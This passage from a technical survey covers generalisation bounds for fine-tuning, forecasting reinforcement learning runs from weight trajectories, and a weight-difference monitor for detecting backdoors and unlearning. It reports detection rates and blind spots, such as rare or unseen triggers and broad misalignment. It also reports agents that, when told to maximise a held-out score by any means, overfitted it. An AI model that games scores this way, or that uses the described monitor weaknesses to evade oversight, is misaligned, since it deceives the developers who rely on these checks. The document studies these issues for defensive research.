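If a developer tries many models on the same held-out problems and keeps the best, the winning score partly reflects luck. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, control this with another counting argument. They let an AI research agent submit up to 50 models and told it only whether each one beat the best so far. Few sequences of such replies are possible, so with 5,000 held-out examples the penalty rises only from 2.4 points at the first improvement to 4.7 at the seventh.

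The same idea may explain why reusing test sets has done less harm in practice than theory suggests. On eight datasets, Bertran and colleagues summarised what an agent had learned in a prompt of at most 32 tokens. A fresh agent that had never seen the held-out data could largely reproduce the results from that prompt. The researchers also gave agents access to the held-out data and told them to maximise the score by any means. In 38 of 102 cases, the score on that data was more than 10% better than on a second, untouched set. Those gains disappeared when another agent tried to reproduce them from a short prompt.

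Compression bounds are more useful for explaining why a model had to generalise than for certifying that it does, since a held-out test already measures how well it generalises.

### Other inputs and unmeasured behaviour

Both kinds of guarantee concern an average over one source of prompts. A model with 90% average accuracy could fail every time on a tenth of those prompts. A backdoor whose trigger appears once in a million prompts barely changes the average, so neither guarantee can rule it out, however small the penalty.

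The guarantee no longer holds if the source of the prompts changes. For a safety judge, this includes a change in the model whose answers it checks, or in that model's system prompt. Zhu and colleagues tested each of their students in the other three domains. The mathematics student's guaranteed score was above the base model's in all three, by up to 25.9 points, but the database student's guaranteed score in mathematics was 4 points below the base model's. The two updates are almost the same size, at 7,726 and 7,987 bits, so their size did not indicate which one would transfer. These cross-domain guarantees came from labelled prompts in the new domain, so they are ordinary held-out tests.

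A short file also doesn't limit changes in behaviour that the score doesn't measure. The eight-number robot update takes up only 128 bits, but it cut success on other tasks by a third. By contrast, the repaired mathematics adapter of David and colleagues stayed closer to the base model on other tasks than the clean adapter did, but they don't take this as evidence of a general rule.

The theorem applies to any score with fixed limits, including one that training never used. For example, a developer could bound the rate of misaligned answers, but would first have to suspect the problem, and would need a program that recognises such answers and enough prompts of the kind that might provoke them.

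## Forecasting a training run and its results from the weights

A generalisation bound limits how far an average score can fall, but it does not predict the update that training will produce. Researchers have tried to make such forecasts at different stages. Before a run, if the update has only a few adjustable numbers, they can test some settings of those numbers and estimate the scores of the others. During a run, they can extrapolate from the path the weights have followed so far. After a run, they can search the update for signs of what the model learned. Most of the evidence is about forecasts made during reinforcement learning.

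### One direction that carries the gain

Cai and colleagues decomposed the updates from finished training runs and kept only the strongest singular direction of each. They then scaled this piece up to the size of the whole update:

$$\Delta\hat W = \frac{\lVert \Delta W\rVert}{\lVert \sigma_1u_1v_1^\top\rVert}\;\sigma_1u_1v_1^\top$$

In one reinforcement learning run, the strongest direction made up 19% of the update's size, so this step scaled it up about fivefold. With the scaled direction added, the base model reached, on average, 99% of the fully trained model's reasoning accuracy.

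Other kinds of training gave very different results. The table shows MATH-500 accuracy as a percentage of the fully trained model's accuracy. In distillation, a model learns from the outputs of a stronger one.

| Training | Average size of update | Strongest direction only | Strongest 10% of directions | Strongest 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 0.01 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Preference training (DPO) | 0.79 | 62% | 75% | 93% |
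| Distillation on the model's own answers | 1.46 | 56% | 72% | 89% |
| SFT | 10.75 | 2.5% | 4% | 47% |
| Distillation on given answers | 21.24 | 1.5% | 3% | 23% |

The SFT score of 2.5% means the model lost abilities it already had, since the same base model scored 62% on this test after only a twentieth of a reinforcement learning run. Scaling up one direction of a very large update can easily ruin a model, and the results in the table get worse as update size increases. The contrast between reinforcement learning and SFT may therefore be due as much to the size of the updates as to how well one direction summarises them.

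The finding holds at least partly outside language. *The Low-Rank Structure of VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examined models that control robots. In one of them, keeping only the four strongest directions of each update to a group of layers preserved most of the gain. Removing only those four left the model worse than the base model on five of six benchmarks.

However, an update dominated by one direction does not by itself show whether a training run is going well. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) found that all the reinforcement learning methods it tested began with an output-layer update of this kind. That dominance gradually weakened under methods that rewarded successes and penalised failures about equally. It persisted under methods that mostly penalised failures, which learned quickly at first but did worse on new competition problems. In *Structure Over Scale* (2026), accuracy on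 hard mathematics problems fell from 73.1% with a rank-64 LoRA adapter to 4.7% at rank 128, and the updates from the collapsed runs were also concentrated in a few directions.

### Predicting the end of a run from its first part

Cai and colleagues turned their finding into a way to shorten training, called AlphaRL:

1. At each early checkpoint, compute the strongest output direction of every matrix's update, scaled by its strength.
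2. Divide the checkpoint's accuracy on MATH-500 by the accuracy of the fully trained model.
3. Fit a linear relationship between the scaled directions and this relative accuracy.
4. Work out which direction corresponds to a relative accuracy of 1, and add that update to the base model.

The second step uses the final accuracy, which a developer partway through a run does not yet know. The developer would have to guess it or use a target instead.

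On Qwen3-8B, AlphaRL worked best with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. It raised the model's average on six reasoning tests from 46.3% after 40% of the run to 53.3%, almost the same as the 53.4% from the full run. The claimed 2.5-times speedup is based on this result. AlphaRL closed about two-thirds of the remaining gap with GRPO and about half with RLOO. From the first 10% of the DAPO run, it closed a little under half. In a simple poker game, AlphaRL raised a model's win rate from 43% after 40% of training to 59%, compared with 65% after the full run.

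The high $R^2$ values that Cai and colleagues report are weaker evidence than these scores. $R^2$ measures how well a fitted relationship matches the data, with 1 being a perfect match. Their values average 0.914 and exceed 0.96 for some matrices, but they come from fits that relate the direction to accuracy rather than to time. A direction has thousands of coordinates and a run has far fewer checkpoints, so a good match can easily arise by chance. Twenty random directions in 4,096 dimensions would give an $R^2$ of about 0.995 if the same twenty checkpoints were used for both fitting and scoring.

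Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training*, fitted the path against time instead. For each weight matrix, they listed the changes in all its entries at every early checkpoint and found the single direction $v_1$ that best describes the whole series. They then fitted a line to the distance travelled along it and predicted the weights at a later step $T$:

$$\hat\theta_T = \theta_0 + (aT + b)\,v_1$$

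Wei and colleagues also call their method rank-1, but they use the term differently from Cai and colleagues, whose update is a matrix of rank 1. In Wei and colleagues' method, $v_1$ has a coordinate for every entry of the matrix, so the predicted update can have full rank. The update is one number times a fixed matrix, like $tR$ with a random $R$, except that the matrix comes from early training. Their result shows that the path is nearly straight but does not establish whether each update has low rank.

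They ran GRPO on mathematics problems for 500 steps and made their forecasts from the first 75 or 100. These are the accuracies on the MATH test:

| Model | Base model | Full run | AlphaRL | Straight-line forecast | Share of the run observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 48.2% | 71.5% | 67.3% | 71.6% | 15% |
| Qwen3-4B | 64.0% | 85.5% | 80.7% | 85.6% | 15% |
| Qwen3-8B | 73.9% | 88.5% | 85.0% | 87.4% | 20% |

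For each model, the reported number of observed steps is whichever of the four tried gave the best forecast for step 500. A developer without the finished run for comparison would sometimes choose a worse number, though for forecasts of step 500 the choice changed accuracy by only one to three points.

Further ahead, it matters much more. The next table shows accuracy when the forecast continues to step 1,000.

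| Steps observed | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 78.3% | 22.7% |
| 75 | 73.6% | 50.4% |
| 100 | 61.3% | 82.4% |
| 125 | 50.9% | 85.6% |

Observing more steps made the forecast work for the larger model but fail for the smaller one. Wei and colleagues have no rule for choosing in advance how many steps to observe. Their real runs also stopped at step 500, so we don't know what actual training would have produced at step 1,000.

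### How straight a random path looks

Some of this regularity would appear even if training were a random walk. Wei and colleagues found that the first direction of one matrix's path accounted for 81% of the combined variance of its five strongest directions. For a random walk with many small steps in a very high-dimensional space, the figure is 84%. The walk's position along its first direction also changes almost linearly with time, with an $R^2$ of about 0.96, compared with more than 0.98 for most matrices in the real runs. The accuracy of the predicted models is much better evidence of a real trend, because extending a random walk would not make a model better at mathematics.

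Training is easier to distinguish from chance when each weight is examined separately. A straight line fitted to a one-dimensional random walk has an average $R^2$ of about 0.44. In *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) fitted such lines to individual weights. They found values around 0.8 in reinforcement learning, which indicates steady drift, and around 0.4 in supervised fine-tuning, which is close to the random-walk average. Typical values in reinforcement learning stayed above 0.7 in 13 settings that varied the model, data, algorithm and learning rate.

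Wang and colleagues attribute the steady drift to the noisiness of the reward. The algorithm gives every token in an answer the same credit, so it penalizes good steps in failed solutions and rewards mistakes in successful ones. Over many answers, these errors mostly cancel, while the effects of frequent patterns that go with success accumulate. To test this explanation, they added artificial noise to SFT, which raised the median $R^2$ from 0.43 to as much as 0.58, although still more noise lowered it again. Noise therefore explains part of the difference, but the $R^2$ of noisy SFT remained well below that of reinforcement learning.

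The path eventually bends. *RISE* (2026) found that one direction explained 68% of the variance in the path of its reinforcement learning runs, and three explained about 87%. Extrapolation helped only up to a factor of about 1.3, and the safe distance shrank as the model converged. Wang and colleagues extended a line through the base model and step 300, and accuracy along it rose until about step 900, then fell.

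They got around this by alternating real training with extrapolation. With 20 real steps followed by 100 predicted ones, they needed only 180 real steps to pass 38% on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination. Ordinary training took 1,100 steps to reach that score, hence their claimed speedup of 6.1 times. They report reaching 40% with a more cautious schedule, which needed 900 real steps and was only 1.6 times faster than ordinary training.

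### Runs that a straight line does not predict

In *Low-rank Optimization Trajectories Modeling for LLM RLVR Acceleration*, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) fitted a linear model to the strongest singular direction of each update over the first ten checkpoints and used it to predict the next five. For more than half of the updates, $R^2$ was below zero, so the prediction was worse than using the average of the later values.

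This result seems to contradict Wei and colleagues because the two groups measured different things. Chen and colleagues computed a new singular direction at every checkpoint, and that direction can turn between checkpoints even when the weights move steadily. Wei and colleagues used one fixed direction for the whole observed period, and their $R^2$ measures the fit to a path already observed.

AlphaRL also did less well when Chen and colleagues tested it. After 250 training steps, it trailed ordinary GRPO on three of four Qwen2.5 models, scoring 21.6% against 23.1% on the 7-billion-weight model, for example. Their own method trains a small neural network to predict how LoRA updates will change. It runs 150 steps of real training, jumps ahead using the forecast, and then trains for 100 more steps. It slightly beat 400 steps of ordinary training on all four models, with 37.5% fewer steps.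 But the last 100 steps can repair errors in the forecast, so the final score doesn't show how accurate the forecast was.

### What an extrapolated model can reveal

Extrapolation produces a complete model, so a developer could in principle test it on any prompt and preview side effects before the real run ends. However, Wei and colleagues tested their predicted models only on mathematics, and Wang and colleagues tested theirs only on mathematics and code. Neither group checked whether a predicted model has the same side effects as the real one.

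There is some reason to doubt it. In *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR*, Ye, Dang and colleagues (2026) reduced finished reinforcement learning updates to their strongest singular direction, rescaled as in Cai and colleagues' work, and tested the models' other abilities. In all four models trained purely with reinforcement learning, scores fell by 3.8 to 4.5 points on a safety test and also fell on two tests of general knowledge. Instruction-following got worse in three of the four.

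Ye and colleagues conclude that the weaker directions preserve these other abilities. The rescaling is another possible cause, since it moves the model several times farther along one direction than training did. Either way, a forecast built from that direction alone can be right about mathematics but wrong about the safety score. In a fifth model, which had also gone through SFT, the safety score rose instead, from 45% to 66%.

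Even a perfect forecast of the weights gives only a model to test, and someone still has to ask the right questions.

### A map of scores over a few parameters

When an adapter has only one or two adjustable numbers, a developer can find out what is possible without a training run. Kulkarni and colleagues explored TinyLoRA adapters with Bayesian optimisation, a search method for problems where each trial takes a lot of time or compute and gives a noisy result. A statistical model estimates the score at untested settings, and the search uses these estimates to choose what to test next.

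The statistical model is a Gaussian process. It assumes that nearby settings have similar scores, with a correlation that falls as the distance between them grows. Suppose that scores vary around 0 with a variance of 1, and that one test gives a score of 1 with a noise variance of 0.25. At a new setting whose correlation with the tested one is 0.8, the estimated score is $0.8/1.25 = 0.64$, with a variance of $1 - 0.8^2/1.25 \approx 0.49$. Far from the tested setting, the correlation is almost zero, so the estimate goes back to 0 and the variance to 1. For many tests, the estimate is

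$$\mu(\theta) = k(\theta)^\top (K+\Lambda)^{-1}y$$

where $y$ lists the measured scores, $k(\theta)$ their correlations with the new setting, $K$ their correlations with one another, and $\Lambda$ the noise in each measurement.

Kulkarni and colleagues scored each setting by having the adapted model answer 256 training problems once each. They converted the pass rate to log-odds, which suit a Gaussian process better when rates are close to 0% or 100%. The search then drew a random score function consistent with the results so far and tested its highest point near the best setting found. It widened the search area after a series of successes and narrowed it after a series of failures. It could move each number at most about as far as GRPO could have in the same number of steps.

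For the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, these are the gains in sampled accuracy on MATH-500, in percentage points:

| Trained parameters | Bayesian optimisation | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +5.8 | +4.8 |
| 2 | +7.1 | +2.2 |
| 4 | +10.3 | +6.9 |

Bayesian optimisation used about 30% as much computation as GRPO training, because it runs the model without computing gradients. It can also optimise greedy accuracy directly, which GRPO cannot. Averaged over the 7- and 8-billion-weight models from four families, it passed GRPO's final greedy accuracy after about 2,000 generated answers, while a typical GRPO run generated 101,000. This comparison favours Bayesian optimisation, because GRPO was training for sampled accuracy.

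Bayesian optimisation loses its advantage over GRPO as the number of parameters grows. Testing every combination of ten values per parameter takes 100 tests for two parameters and 100 million for eight, but each search makes only about 400. Almost every possible setting is then far from anything tested, so the Gaussian process cannot be used to predict its score well unless it assumes that scores change very gradually. With eight parameters, Bayesian optimisation no longer beat GRPO on Qwen2.5-7B, though it still did on the mathematics version of the model. With 256 parameters, it trailed GRPO by an average of 4.7 points across the two models.

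This is the only method here that can forecast a training run before it starts. But making the map requires a separate search, and the map covers only one set of random directions. It is also imprecise away from the best settings, where the search runs few tests.

The Gaussian process receives only the settings and the number of correct answers, so its map cannot distinguish a harmless adapter from a harmful one with the same pass rate. A developer could also run a safety test on the 400 tested adapters and map those results, but would first have to choose the test.

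### Reading the finished update

Zhong and Raghunathan tried to detect learned behaviour without knowing what to look for. In *Watch the Weights* (2025), they compare a fine-tuned model with its base model and use the strongest directions of the difference to monitor the finished model. The method requires both sets of weights but none of the fine-tuning data:

1. In each layer, compute $\Delta W$ for the last attention matrix and the last MLP matrix, whose outputs feed directly into the model's activations.
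2. Keep the 20 strongest output directions of each.
3. Run the fine-tuned model on ordinary conversations. For each direction, record the highest and lowest cosine similarity with the activations on any token.
4. Flag a new conversation if any similarity falls outside the recorded range, then widen the range to include it.

If $n$ ordinary conversations arrive in random order, the last one has a $1/n$ chance of setting a new maximum for a given direction and the same chance of setting a new minimum. With $t$ directions, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most about $2t/n$. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 monitored directions, so guaranteeing a false-alarm rate below 1% takes about 256,000 conversations.

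Zhong and Raghunathan tested models with backdoors that switched off their refusal of harmful requests, and models that had undergone unlearning, which is training meant to remove knowledge of a topic. The table gives the share of responses flagged when the input contained the trigger or the unlearned topic, and the share of ordinary conversations flagged by mistake.

| Fine-tuned model | Flagged | False alarms |
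|---|---|---|
| Backdoor, LoRA, five kinds of trigger | 67–100% | 0.2–0.4% |
| Backdoor, full fine-tuning, three kinds | 93–100% | 0.6% |
| Backdoor, reinforcement learning on poisoned feedback | 99.8% | 0.7% |
| Unlearned facts about Harry Potter | 91% | 1.8% |
| Unlearned hazardous biology and cyber knowledge | 36% | 0.7% |
| Unlearned harmful content in general | 95% | 0.9% |

Four of the five LoRA backdoors had a detection rate of 100%. The fifth backdoor's trigger included the words "2024" and "OpenAI", which Zhong and Raghunathan think were too common in the ordinary conversations. They got a much better result with different trigger words.

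The directions also have a causal role in at least some models. Zhong and Raghunathan changed one model's activations along them and recovered 77% of the biology performance it had supposedly unlearned. But the useful direction isn't always the strongest. In one model with poisoned feedback, a direction that cleanly separated prompts with and without the trigger ranked twelfth in its matrix, so a forecast based only on the first direction would have missed it.

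A false alarm rate below 1% can still be too high when the trigger is rare. If one conversation in 10,000 contains the trigger and 0.5% of the others set off an alarm, a developer would have to check about 50 false alarms for each real one.

### Finding behaviour that nobody specified

The monitor can flag a trigger the first time anyone uses it, even if nobody suspected a backdoor. With extrapolation or a map of scores, people have to choose the tests. But an alarm shows only that the activations were unusual, and someone has to read the conversation to find out why.

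Zhong and Raghunathan also used the directions to explore what three released models had learned. They ran a million conversations through OLMo 7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each direction, they collected the conversations with the most extreme similarities and had another language model summarise what these had in common. The summaries mentioned emoji for 26 directions in Qwen and for only one or two in each of the other models. In a follow-up test on 50 suitable prompts, Qwen also used emoji most often, in 50% of its responses, compared with 26% for OLMo and 6% for Llama. All three models had directions related to prompts for Midjourney, an image generator, which the researchers had not expected.

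This kind of audit can only find behaviour that occurs in the conversations, so it misses a backdoor if none of them contains the trigger. The audit also gives a poor picture of the training data. Political content made up roughly 2 to 4% of the two OLMo fine-tuning datasets that the researchers sampled, but none of the summaries mentioned politics. The researchers point out that training on a topic does not always change how a model behaves.

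A broad change in character may be harder to detect than a backdoor, because the monitor learns its normal range from the fine-tuned model's ordinary conversations. If fine-tuning has made the model give slightly worse advice on every subject, the monitor will treat that advice as normal. Emergent misalignment may be partly this kind of change, and the tests on backdoors and unlearning do not show whether the method would detect it.
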